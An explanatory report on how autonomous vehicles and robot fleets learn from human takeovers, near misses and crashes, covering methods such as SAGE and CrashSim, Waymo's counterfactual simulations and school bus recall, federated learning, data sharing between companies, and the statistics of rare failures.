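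Their filter relies on the assumption that policies fail when other road users behave unexpectedly, but a policy can also fail in a familiar situation. If a car has always misjudged the same kerb, nothing in the scene is unusual, so the filter would discard a takeover that revealed a real fault along with the needless ones.

### Should the car decide when to ask for help?

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, let the system trigger the takeover itself. Their method, SAGE, calculates a fear score from the predicted probability of a violation and the world model's uncertainty. An expert takes over when the score exceeds a threshold, which falls when the world model has recently made large errors. Unlike the fear model of Lipton and colleagues, this score can stop a dangerous action before it happens.

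SAGE also estimates whether each takeover was worth learning from. It gives the expert's action a weight of

$$\omega=\exp\big(Q(s,a_{\text{expert}})-Q(s,a_{\text{car}})\big),$$

where $Q$ is the estimated future reward, including a penalty for fear. If the expert's action scores 1 higher than the car's, its weight is about 2.7, and if it scores 1 lower, about 0.37. A needless takeover therefore counts for less than a useful one, though it still has some influence. But the estimate comes from the same system that needed help. If its critic wrongly rates the car's dangerous action highly, SAGE will give little weight to the correction it most needs.

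The researchers built simulated scenes from Waymo's driving logs and made the surrounding traffic more dangerous. In 100 such scenes not used in training, SAGE's policy collided in 13.2%, compared with 43.8% for a standard reinforcement learning method and 29.0% for an earlier method that used a fear signal. Unlike the other two methods, SAGE had learned from a separately trained expert policy, which may explain much of the difference.

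A fairer comparison comes from a physical test in which an indoor vehicle, moving at less than half a metre per second, had to get past fixed and moving obstacles. It reached its goal in all 80 attempts with SAGE and in 70 of 80 with HG-DAgger, which also learns from takeovers. These conditions are very different from road driving. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that poor fear estimates can make takeovers late or unnecessary. If the world model neither predicts a danger nor is uncertain about it, there may be no takeover at all, whereas a watchful person might still notice the danger.

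### Moving a late correction earlier

A person who takes over for a good reason may still do so too late. If a supervisor brakes hard at the last moment, a car that learns to copy this will do the same. Ren and colleagues tried to correct for late and needless takeovers together, using 11,162 recordings from real vehicles.

The deployed model proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds. For moments shortly before a driver takes over, the researchers add noisy variants of these paths and copies of the driver's correction that start between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier. At 10 metres per second, braking two seconds earlier gives the car another 20 metres to stop. Some shifted corrections don't fit the road, such as a turn that begins before the junction, so the system needs to rank the candidates.

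A scoring network learns from ordinary driving to prefer paths close to what the driver did. In the six seconds before a takeover, it counts this lesson only a tenth as much and also minimises

$$\log\big(1+e^{\,s_{\text{recorded}}-s_{\text{others}}}\big),$$

where $s_{\text{recorded}}$ is the score of the recorded path and $s_{\text{others}}$ is a kind of average over the alternatives. This lowers the recorded path's relative score without specifying which alternative was right. The system then replaces the recorded path as a training example only if another candidate scores clearly higher. If the takeover was needless, one of the model's own plans can win. Finally, the driving model trains on the revised examples. This is supervised learning, although it uses a learned score much as reinforcement learning might.

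Ren and colleagues tested the result in closed-loop scenes they had reconstructed from other real takeovers, with simulated camera and laser-sensor data. The table gives the percentage of the 587 scenes that the car passed.

| Scene | Deployed model | Copying the recordings | Revised examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.94 | 84.90 | 92.65 |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | 61.40 | 78.95 | 82.46 |
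| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.82 | 38.78 | 51.02 |
| Junction | 67.72 | 74.07 | 77.25 |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.55 | 63.83 | 72.34 |
| All scenes | 70.87 | 75.30 | 81.60 |

The number of failed scenes fell from 171 to 145 when the model copied the recordings, and to 108 with the revised examples. Copying slightly worsened the car's response to vehicles cutting in, which fits the concern about late corrections. When Ren and colleagues replaced examples much more freely, changing 78% of them instead of 34%, overall success fell by about 2 percentage points, so the recorded driving was often worth keeping.

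The earliest corrections seem to matter most. The success rate was 75.9% when the largest shift was 1.5 seconds and 81.5% when it was 2.5 seconds. The researchers report only one figure for each setting, so some of the increase could come from variation between training runs.

This is the most direct evidence here that real takeovers can improve a driving policy, but it has important limits. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, so a driver behind could not react when the car braked earlier. The listed checks cover collisions and valid output but not progress, so a car that stopped too readily might still pass. The researchers did not test the updated model on a road.

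### From reconstructed scenes to the road

OpenDriveLab developed *World Engine* with Huawei and the Shanghai Innovation Institute. According to OpenDriveLab, the pretrained driving model helps find scenes in real logs where it is prone to fail. Another model then generates dangerous variations of these scenes, such as cut-ins and near misses, for reinforcement learning. Most of the dangerous events in this training are therefore generated rather than recorded. How much such training helps can depend heavily on the planner being trained. In simulated tests in *CriticalScenes* (2026), training on generated scenes reduced one planner's collision rate from 52.7% to 28.2%, but another's only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

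Ren and colleagues note that World Engine reported improvements in road tests as well as simulation. According to a post on the Substack page kashyap7x, the road tests covered 200 kilometres. Even if the car had no collisions over that distance, the tests could rule out only collision rates above about one per 67 kilometres, at 95% confidence. Zhou and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 kilometres between takeovers for self-driving cars in the United States, which is 235 times the distance tested.

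## How do near misses spread through a fleet, and between companies?

A correction learned from one car's takeover helps other cars only once it reaches their software. If every vehicle in a fleet runs the same program, a single update can deliver the correction to thousands of cars within days. But an update can also give them all the same new fault. In autumn 2025, for example, a software release led cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, to drive past stopped school buses.

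### From one event to every vehicle

When a robotaxi narrowly misses a cyclist who comes out from behind a parked van, other cars can benefit only after a person or a program notices the event and the car uploads its recording. Engineers then search the fleet's records for similar cases, rebuild the scene in a simulator and change the driving software by retraining a network or rewriting code. They test the new version on this event and older ones, then release it to some vehicles before the rest.

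Companies document only parts of this cycle. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo analysed each takeover for possible collisions and near misses. If the analysis revealed a weakness, engineers used a simulation of the event to develop and test a software change. They also kept the event in a library for testing later versions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the school bus fault, which covers field monitoring, an analysis of rising event rates, a software change, validation and a staged release.

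The recall report doesn't specify what the cars uploaded, how engineers searched for similar events, or whether they retrained a network. It's fairly safe to infer that the cars uploaded recordings and that engineers did search, because they can't replay a recording they don't have or find a rising rate from a single case. They may also have retrained a network, but Waymo mentions nothing more specific than "software changes".

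Until the release arrives, the other cars still have the fault. If the fault causes $p$ events per mile, the fleet drives $m$ miles a week, and the fix takes $w$ weeks, the expected number of further events is $p \times m \times w$. In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, a fault that causes one event per million miles would cause about 16 more events during an eight-week fix.

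### Time to collision and its blind spots

A fleet records far more driving than anyone can watch, so engineers need a rule for picking out possible near misses. A common choice is time to collision, which Gao and colleagues also used to test TakeVLA:

$$\text{TTC}=\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}.$$

A car 20 metres from a stopped van and approaching it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. The calculation assumes that both vehicles keep their current speed and direction.

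That assumption causes false alarms. A car rolling up to a queue at a red light can have the same 2 seconds, yet it needs to brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared to stop within 20 metres. Suppose a rule flags one moment in every 100 miles, and one flagged moment in 200 shows a real problem. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would produce 20,000 recordings, 100 of them useful. Engineers can lower the threshold to reduce false alarms, but then they lose the less extreme near misses. The right threshold also depends on the vehicle, because 1 second at this speed is enough for the better-braking vehicle in the earlier example but too little for the other.

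Time to collision also misses some dangers. If two cars travel 5 metres apart at 30 metres per second, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite. But if the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the gap disappears in 1.1 seconds, which may be before the driver behind has reacted. A car also can't measure its gap to a child hidden by a parked car, or to a pedestrian its sensors fail to detect. In the pedestrian's case, the fault that causes a near miss can also prevent the car from recording it. A car that rolls past a stopped school bus may have nothing in front of it, although a child could step out at any moment. To find such events, a fleet needs a trigger based on the rules of the road, or reports from people outside the car.

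### What would have happened without the takeover?

A takeover is another possible trigger, but it does not show whether the car would have crashed. In 2020, Waymo addressed this with counterfactual simulation, which estimates what would have happened if the person had not taken over.

The simulation began with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. Engineers fed the recorded sensor data into the software version that had been driving that day and calculated the path the car would have taken. They then checked whether this path overlapped with the recorded path of any other road user.

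The simulated car could overlap with another road user's recorded path even when no real collision would have followed, because other people's recorded movements were partly a response to the takeover. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian on the pavement, and the operator, seeing that the pedestrian won't cross, takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind never needs to brake. If the simulated car keeps slowing and the car behind follows its recorded path, the two will collide, although a real driver would probably have braked. Waymo therefore replaced the recorded path with one generated by a model of human collision avoidance, which brakes or swerves after a realistic reaction time. If the vehicles still touched, Waymo counted a simulated contact and estimated its severity.

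The method gave 29 simulated contacts from 6.1 million miles driven with operators around Phoenix in 2019. Those miles, plus 65,000 driven without an operator up to September 2020, included 18 actual contacts. The table lists them by type.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, such as at a junction | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
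| Head-on or opposite-direction sideswipe | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the car | 1 | 2 |

In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car. A learner that received only the actual contacts would therefore get many collisions it could do little about and only one angled collision. The takeovers added 14 angled cases. They also included five of the eight most serious events, those in which an airbag deployed or would have been expected to. Because the operators prevented these crashes, the crash record lacked some of the cases most worth learning from.

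More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Since there were 29 simulated contacts, there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles or so. If engineers had labelled every takeover as an averted collision, more than 99.9% of the labels would have been wrong.

Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive. The model of human behavior gave only one response to each situation, but real reaction times vary enough to affect whether a collision happens. The model was also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the counts.

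A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so this kind of simulation has no takeover to start from. In January 2026, Waymo used a model for a different comparison, between its car and a human driver. On 23 January, one of its cars struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. Waymo's model predicted that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

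The 2020 simulations replaced a human's response with the software's, and this one does the reverse. That helps in judging whether the car reacted well but is less useful for finding out how to avoid the collision. The car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour. With the same braking over the same distance, a car approaching at just under 16 would have stopped in time ($\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx 15.9$). A comparison that starts when the child appears can't show whether the car should already have been going slower. NHTSA opened an investigation into that wider question, including whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school.

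### The school bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's software had a feature that kept its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025, the company introduced a release that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the release was in wide use by mid-September. According to NHTSA's recall report, the new predictions sometimes made the software treat a waiting Waymo car as blocking the school bus. The car then drove on to get out of the way, while children might still be getting on or off.

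The feature for making way was older than the August release and had worked with the earlier predictions, but in its report Waymo attributes the fault to the feature's combination with the new ones. A library of past near misses is meant to catch such side effects before release, but this works only if the library contains a similar scene and the test checks for the right mistake.

On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back. The company later classified this as the first known case of a fault in which the software gave priority to moving out of the way when it should have stayed stopped for a school bus. In October, engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction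 outside the normal schedule. After validation, the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

The last update came 56 days after the first known event. The fault affected 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with it, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and Waymo filed it on 10 December. Every affected vehicle already had the new software by then, so the recall created a public record of the fault but required no further repair.

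Much of the outside evidence came from schools and journalists. NHTSA had opened its investigation on 17 October after a media report of one incident in Atlanta. Austin's school district had fitted all 519 of its buses with cameras that record illegal passing. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's lawyer wrote on 20 November that five violations had occurred since Waymo's 5 November letter about the software updates. Some of these cars may not yet have received the correction, since the staged release ended on 17 November. On 24 November, an NHTSA official, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo by email whether it had implemented an appropriate fix, although by Waymo's dates the whole fleet had received one a week earlier.

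In early December, the district provided seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Its transport director said that after the test there were two or three more violations. A test of this size would probably miss a rare fault. If a car wrongly drives on in one of every 1,000 encounters, there is about a 90% chance that it makes no mistake in 100 trials.

One later violation had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended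 stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the stop. The NTSB's findings are still preliminary.

NHTSA later opened a second investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and some violations may have gone uncited.

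Cars therefore illegally passed stopped school buses again, but it is less clear whether the original fault recurred. The January case was caused by a mistaken human answer, which had nothing to do with making way for the bus, so a car can reach the same outcome after engineers have removed one cause. The recall may also have described the problem too narrowly. Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the faulty release. A fixed check like those of Zhong and colleagues could block any movement past an extended stop arm, whatever the reason. But it would still depend on the car recognising the bus and its signals, which the car in the January case had asked the assistant to confirm.

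A company can also shorten the delay by temporarily restricting its fleet while engineers work on a permanent change, as Waymo did in its recall over flooded roads. On faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop for water that could be too deep to cross. By the time Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) in May, all affected vehicles had received what it called an interim remedy. Such a restriction can protect the fleet, but it may also keep cars away from roads they could safely use.

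### Learning from the people who help robots

Fleets of delivery and warehouse robots can use the same cycle, with remote operators in place of drivers. When a robot gets stuck or its danger score is high, it stops and alerts an operator, who steers it out of trouble. The system stores the situation with the operator's actions. Engineers periodically retrain a shared policy on the combined records and send it to all the robots.

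Pooling matters most for rare events. If a robot meets a certain hazard once in 1,000 hours, one robot working ten hours a day will meet it about every 100 days, while a fleet of 100 will meet it about once a day. One intervention could then help all of them if their policies, surroundings and bodies are similar enough for the same response to work.

The number of people needed depends on how often the robots ask. If each of 100 robots requests help once an hour and each request takes three minutes, five operators are busy on average:

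$$100 \times 1 \times \frac{3}{60}=5.$$

Requests also come in clusters, so a fleet with only five operators would often keep robots waiting. Remote help is therefore better suited to situations in which a robot can safely stop and wait, as it usually can in a corridor, than to emergencies such as sliding toward the stairs. If the danger model's threshold is low enough that the robots ask twice as often, the average workload doubles to ten operators, and many of the new records may show a person approving what the robot was going to do anyway. If the threshold is too high, the robots don't ask for help with some dangers, and the shared data leaves those out.

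The operator's answers also need checking before other robots learn from them. Suppose a fleet had automatically stored the January exchange in Austin as a training example. The camera images would show a school bus with extended stop arms, but the label would mark its signals as inactive. Retraining on that example would spread one person's mistake to every car. The mistake could then affect the whole fleet until someone found the wrong label, rather than one vehicle for a few seconds. There is no evidence that Waymo did this. Engineers could look for wrong labels by comparing the operator's answer with what happened next or with other sources, such as the bus's own cameras.

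### Sharing updates instead of recordings

Recordings from cars and robots are large, and they can contain faces, number plates or the inside of someone's home. Federated learning avoids collecting them in one place. Each robot, or each company's server, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changed network parameters. A central server combines them, usually as a weighted average:

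$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k .$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for the parameters from participant $k$, $n_k$ is its number of training examples, and $n$ is the total. The server sends the average back to everyone, and the next round begins.

Averaging can weaken a lesson that only one participant has learned. Suppose ten delivery robots have equal amounts of data, and one of them has fallen down a staircase that the others have never visited. Its local training raises the danger score for driving forward at the top step from 0 to 0.9, and the other nine leave the score at 0. If we simplify by assuming that averaging the parameters also averages the scores, the shared model gives

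$$\frac{0.9+9\times 0}{10}=0.09.$$

With a threshold of 0.2, all ten robots would now accept the movement, including the one that fell. If that robot trains on its fall again in every round, and the others don't change the score, the shared score rises to 0.17 in the second round and 0.24 in the third. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, it would take 252 rounds to pass 0.2. A model trained on pooled recordings would not have this problem, because the other robots have no data about the staircase to contradict the fall, but it would still have to learn from a fall that makes up a tiny share of the data.

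The server can give participants with failures more weight, but then a robot with a broken sensor also has more influence. Engineers who receive only parameters can't look at the recording to check what happened, correct a label or rescore the event under a stricter definition of failure. Federated averaging also requires the participants to use compatible networks, which is easy within one fleet and harder between companies with different sensors and software. Although the recordings stay where they are, the updates can reveal information about them, so a company that considers its safety knowledge a trade secret may be almost as reluctant to send an update as to send the recording.

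### Why companies keep crash data to themselves

The technical problem may be the smaller obstacle to sharing near misses between companies. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of self-driving companies who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. The interviews covered current data practices, difficulties with sharing and what the employees would ideally like to do.

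The interviews pointed to two barriers that Sandhaus and colleagues describe as previously unknown. The first is that data on crashes and near-crashes takes a lot of work to prepare and contains knowledge about the models and infrastructure a company uses to improve safety. Sharing it is politically difficult even between teams in the same company. The second is that employees regarded safety knowledge as private and as a competitive advantage for their company. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of incentive, more than a lack of tools.

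Twelve interviews can reveal reasons that a survey might miss, but they can't establish how common those reasons are across the industry. The interviewees worked with the data every day but may not have been the ones who decide whether to release it. Still, their explanation is plausible. If a company has paid for a million miles of driving to find one unusual failure, sharing the recording saves a competitor that expense. The public benefits if both companies avoid the next crash, but the company that shared the recording pays most of the cost.

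The researchers propose that companies, regulators, academics and the public debate which safety knowledge should be public. They suggest a shared virtual platform of crash-prone road scenes, where companies can exchange scenes without revealing the models that handled them. They also suggest standard safety assessments, universities as intermediaries, ways to offset the cost of preparing data, and carefully designed legal requirements to share.

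With a shared scene from the school bus case, another company could simulate its own car waiting beside a bus with flashing lights, vary the bus's movements, and check that the car never leaves too early. It wouldn't need Waymo's sensor recordings or prediction model. Waymo's correction might be useless to the other company, whose software may not have the same fault, but the test would still be worth running. Sharing a scene also avoids some problems caused by differences between vehicles, because each company can simulate its own sensors and brakes. However, the scene must contain enough detail to reproduce the difficulty, and its owner may be least willing to reveal that detail.

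### What regulators receive

Regulators can require reports that companies would not volunteer. In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order covers crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2023), in *AVOID*, described the reporting thresholds at that time. For automated driving systems, companies had to report crashes with injury or property damage. For driver assistance, which requires a person to supervise, they had to report crashes that involved a death, a trip to hospital, a towed vehicle, an airbag deployment or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA amended the order in 2025, but a crash is still what triggers a report.

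California has required manufacturers that test self-driving cars to report a collision with damage, injury or death within ten days, using the state's own form. In Europe, new rules require vehicles with higher levels of automation to carry event data recorders, often called black boxes. According to Sandhaus and colleagues, these don't record detailed information about the location, trajectory, time or context of an event. The recorders therefore provide more evidence about the vehicle than about the situation another car would need to recognise.

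A near miss can fall outside crash reporting. When a Waymo car hit the child in Santa Monica, NHTSA opened an investigation within six days. The school bus violations caused no collision, and the agency first learned of one through the media. Waymo's monitoring had found an event almost four weeks before NHTSA opened its school bus investigation. Crash reporting can therefore miss a fault when sharing information about it would help most.

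AVOID shows how much researchers can assemble from the records that do become public. Zheng and colleagues combined reports up to March 2023 with news coverage, weather data and maps. They started with 3,844 NHTSA records, some of them duplicates, 560 crash reports and 687 disengagement reports from California, and 52 news reports. The processed entries describe the vehicle, its movement before the crash, the road, the outcome and the points of contact. Most of the vehicles weren't self-driving cars in the usual sense. Driver assistance was in use in 58% of the crashes, automated driving in 25%, and neither in the remaining 17%.

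These records can help engineers decide which situations to test, for instance by showing that crashes often happen at junctions or that the front of the vehicle is the most common point of contact. But many entries don't give the severity, and the news reports are skewed towards serious accidents, with 43.8% involving a death or an incapacitating injury.

Public crash reports contain far too little detail to train a safety critic directly. If a car records its state and action ten times a second, the last ten seconds before a crash provide 100 transitions. A crash form reduces these to one row, perhaps with a single speed and a short description. Sandhaus and colleagues report that even the most comprehensive public datasets lack exact times, precise locations and continuous movement data. Researchers can recover a rough trajectory from video in a news report, as Zheng and colleagues demonstrate,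 but only if someone filmed the crash from a useful angle.

Recall reports also lack sensor data, but they can describe a cause that crash forms omit. Waymo's school bus report describes the conflict between making way and staying put in enough detail for a competitor to write a test. The report became public in December 2025, almost three months after the first known event.

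## How many failures does it take, and who bears them?

When companies don't share their crash data, each fleet may have to go through the same failure before it can learn from it. If five companies each need 500 failures to train similar danger models, they have 2,500 failures in total, and sharing one set of 500 records could in principle avoid 2,000 of them. The other 500 would still have to happen, and experiments often leave these failures out of their headline figures.

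### Counting failures on both sides

Suppose the source data cost $F$ failures. Each receiving agent would have $f$ failures while learning without the data, and has $r$ with them. If $N$ agents use the data, the number of failures avoided is

$$N(f-r)-F.$$

With $F=500$, $f=20$ and $r=5$, each receiving agent avoids 15 failures. Thirty-three agents avoid 495, just short of the original 500, so sharing reduces total failures only when there are at least 34 receiving agents. A researcher who tested one receiving agent and counted only its own failures would report a 75% reduction, even though total failures had risen from 20 to 505.

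The answer depends heavily on how well the knowledge transfers. If different brakes or a different body raise $r$ to 15, sharing reduces the total number of failures only from the 101st agent. If the data make the receiving agent worse, as they seem to have done for the Piper robot in CrossSafe's tests, sharing doesn't reduce the total for any number of agents. Some methods also need new failures from each receiving agent. In the first navigation task that Luo and colleagues used to test MESA, the small dataset from the new environment contained about 15 violations, which would cancel the whole reduction in failures in this example.

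Thananjeyan and colleagues staged failures to train Recovery RL's critic, but left them out of the ratio of successes to violations. The recordings for their physical robot contained 649 transitions with a violation. If the robot had then succeeded 99 times without a violation, it would have scored 100, or about 0.15 with the staged violations included. The omission favours Recovery RL over the unconstrained agent, which needed no staged failures, but not over the methods that used a critic trained on the same recordings.

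### Weighing failures by harm

The formula treats all failures as equally bad, but a simulated crash injures nobody and a real one may kill. If $w_s$ is the average harm of a source failure and $w_r$ that of a receiving agent's failure, the harm avoided is

$$N\,w_r(f-r)-w_s F.$$

Suppose the 500 source failures are gentle bumps against foam blocks, each a fiftieth as harmful as a failure in use. Together they do as much harm as 10 failures in use, and sharing them prevents more harm than that even if only one agent learns from them. If the source failures are road crashes, each ten times as harmful as a failure in use, at least 334 agents must learn from them before sharing prevents more harm than the crashes caused.

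The same weights apply to failures avoided. FARL reduced failed episodes by 43.6% in simulation, so it prevented no harm, and the result is useful only as evidence of what might happen on a physical robot.

A total also doesn't show who was harmed. If engineers use the Tallinn bus collision to improve other delivery robots, most of the benefit will go to people other than the injured passengers. Those passengers didn't agree to be put at risk, unlike an operator who steers a robot arm into a plastic obstacle. Using the record of a crash that would have happened anyway causes no further harm, so its $F$ is effectively zero. But if a company puts unready vehicles on the road partly to collect data, the resulting crashes should be counted in $F$.

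### What each source of failures costs and distorts

Simulation is the least harmful source of failures. Agents can crash thousands of times, which takes only computing time and the work of building the simulator. The distortion comes from whatever the simulator gets wrong, such as friction, sensor noise or how hard a motor can push, so a critic's warnings may come too late on the real robot.

Staged failures happen on real hardware, so the friction and sensor readings are real. Staging them takes operator time (30 to 60 minutes per task for FARL) and causes some wear. It is practical only for mild failures, which rules out a collision with a cyclist, for example. Staging also limits the data to failures that someone thought of. Thananjeyan and colleagues advise collecting a diverse set of trajectories that violate constraints in different ways, yet their own navigation program steered toward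 the nearest obstacle. Those collisions may look quite different from ones where a robot clips an obstacle while heading for something else. This could be one reason their physical robot's critic rated every violating action as safe, although they didn't test that explanation.

Accidents are the only source that shows which failures happen in use, and they are also the most harmful source. But accident records omit the crashes that somebody prevented, and Waymo's operators appear to have prevented most of the angled collisions in Phoenix.

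To generate crashes, a model takes a recording of ordinary driving and changes what the other vehicles do until a crash or near miss follows. Nobody is hurt, and one recording can yield many crashes. But the generated drivers may not behave like real ones. If they accelerate into the policy's car without ever braking, the policy may learn to handle attacks that rarely occur and remain unprepared for ordinary mistakes.

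### Why driving data contain so few crashes

Researchers accept the drawbacks of generated crashes because real ones are rare. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) takes its title from this problem. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* that crashes and severe near-crashes make up a very small share even of datasets covering tens of millions of miles.

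Suppose one type of crash happens once in 10 million miles. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would record about ten a year, which may be enough to notice the problem but not to measure it well. The relative error of an estimated crash rate is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of crashes observed, so an error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, or almost ten years of driving.

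The shortage of crash data gets worse as the cars get safer. If engineers halve the crash rate, the fleet produces half as many examples per mile and needs twice as many miles to measure the next improvement. The remaining crashes are also likely to come from unusual situations with different causes. Reweighting, the common remedy for class imbalance, can't supply types of crash that nobody has recorded.

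### What a test without failures can rule out

A system that never fails during a test may still fail in use. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

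This is the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be 1%. To show that the type of crash in the last example happens less than once in 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 30 million miles without one. Strictly, engineers would have to restart the count whenever they changed the software in a way that could affect the crash rate.

Experiments with physical robots are usually far too small to rule out failure rates that would matter in daily use. SAGE's indoor vehicle reached its goal in all 80 attempts, but its true failure rate could still be as high as almost 4%. At that rate, a delivery robot making 100 trips a day would fail nearly four times daily. X-Safe's arm hit nothing in 45 runs across two tests, but even if we pool the tests, its collision rate could be as high as about 6%.

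The trials also have to be independent and resemble the intended use. For example, three hundred runs past the same box mostly show how the robot behaves near that box.

Comparing two systems takes more data. Researchers need about 430 trials of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 10% to 5% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 4,700 of each for a drop from 1% to 0.5%. In either case the two systems would fail roughly 65 to 70 times in total, so the number of failures needed to show that a danger model halves the failure rate hardly changes as failures become rarer. Large effects are much easier to establish. X-Safe, for example, reduced collisions from 25 in 25 runs to none in 25, which left little doubt that it helped.

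### nuCrash: generated crashes for testing

Peng and colleagues built nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenes, by inserting patterns from real crashes into ordinary driving scenes. The crash patterns come from reconstructed events in SHRP2, an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. The ordinary scenes come from nuScenes, which contains 1,000 recordings of 20 seconds each.

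Their generator, CrashSim, creates each scene in four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives an overhead picture and a written description of the traffic. It picks a nearby vehicle that could plausibly come into conflict with the car under test, using statistics on American crash types as a guide.
2. CrashSim searches the SHRP2 events for a similar situation. It compares the type of conflict, the event and the vehicles' movements over two seconds, and uses no crash pattern if the best match is too weak.
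3. It takes the next six seconds of the matching event and converts them into distances and changes of direction for every half-second. It can then apply the same movement from the chosen vehicle's position in the new scene.
4. A diffusion model generates paths for all the surrounding vehicles. CrashSim steers the chosen vehicle toward the retrieved movement and a collision, with penalties for leaving the road or hitting anyone else.

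The retrieved pattern also sets when the other driver should appear to notice the danger and when emergency braking should begin. Earlier generators often omitted this reaction. In the real crashes, the emergency response took up 32% of the sequence before and including the collision. It took up 22% in CrashSim's generated crashes, and only 12% when CrashSim ran without the retrieved crashes. Retrieval closes half the gap, but the generated drivers still react for too short a time.

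The researchers also compared CrashSim's mix of crash types with the real mix. The total variation distance between them was 0.093, meaning about 9% of CrashSim's crashes would have to change category for the two to match. Without GPT-4o's choice of vehicle, the distance was 0.281. Since CrashSim receives real crash statistics and movements as guidance, these checks partly measure how well it follows them. They are weaker evidence that it can reproduce kinds of crash it was never given.

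The scenes are also less varied than their number suggests. Each nuScenes recording supplies about four scenes on average, and many generated crashes may share the same few SHRP2 patterns.

Peng and colleagues used nuCrash to test five driving planners, which choose a car's path. On a score that combines several measures, the best and worst planners differed by 0.08 in ordinary nuScenes driving and by 0.58 in nuCrash. The planners that learned from data mostly had more severe collisions, while the rule-based ones tended to swerve and brake roughly or fail to finish the route. One planner, trained by imitation, often braked late or not at all when the car ahead slowed down.

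A GPT-4o evaluator recommended giving this planner more training examples of braking cars, but the researchers didn't try it. They leave training on nuCrash to future work and caution that such training mustn't make ordinary driving worse. So far, nuCrash has exposed weaknesses in planners, but there is no evidence that training on it reduces collisions.

### Does training on generated data reduce collisions?

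In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy, but they generate camera views instead of crashes. Dashboard cameras record many rare situations, such as animals on the road or workers directing traffic. But most of these recordings show only the view ahead, and driving models often take input from several cameras.

OpenLongTail estimates the car's path and the distance to each visible object from the front video. It then shifts the visible parts of the scene into the positions where side cameras would see them. For the rear cameras it uses earlier frames, because the road behind the car was recently in front of it. A diffusion model fills in the rest, one camera at a time, and keeps the scene consistent by using the views it has already made.

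The researchers checked the generated views against real ones in 218 clips from unfamiliar scenes. A program matched points between neighbouring generated views, and 82% of the matches fitted the geometry of the cameras, compared with 19% for the best of four other methods. Individual pixels were much less accurate, typically off by more than a fifth of the full brightness range. The views are therefore plausible reconstructions, and they could omit a cyclist who was beside the car but never in front of it.

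Liu and colleagues used the generated views to continue training Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model for driving. The model learned by imitating the recorded driving, without reinforcement learning, and the recordings didn't have to contain a crash. The table shows the results in simulated versions of rare situations. The driving score combines several aspects of performance; higher is better.

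| Additional training data | Collision rate (%) | Driving score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 58.8 | 0.534 |
| 10,000 ordinary trajectories | 11.1 | 0.716 |
| Ordinary and rare, real side views | 0.0 | 0.764 |
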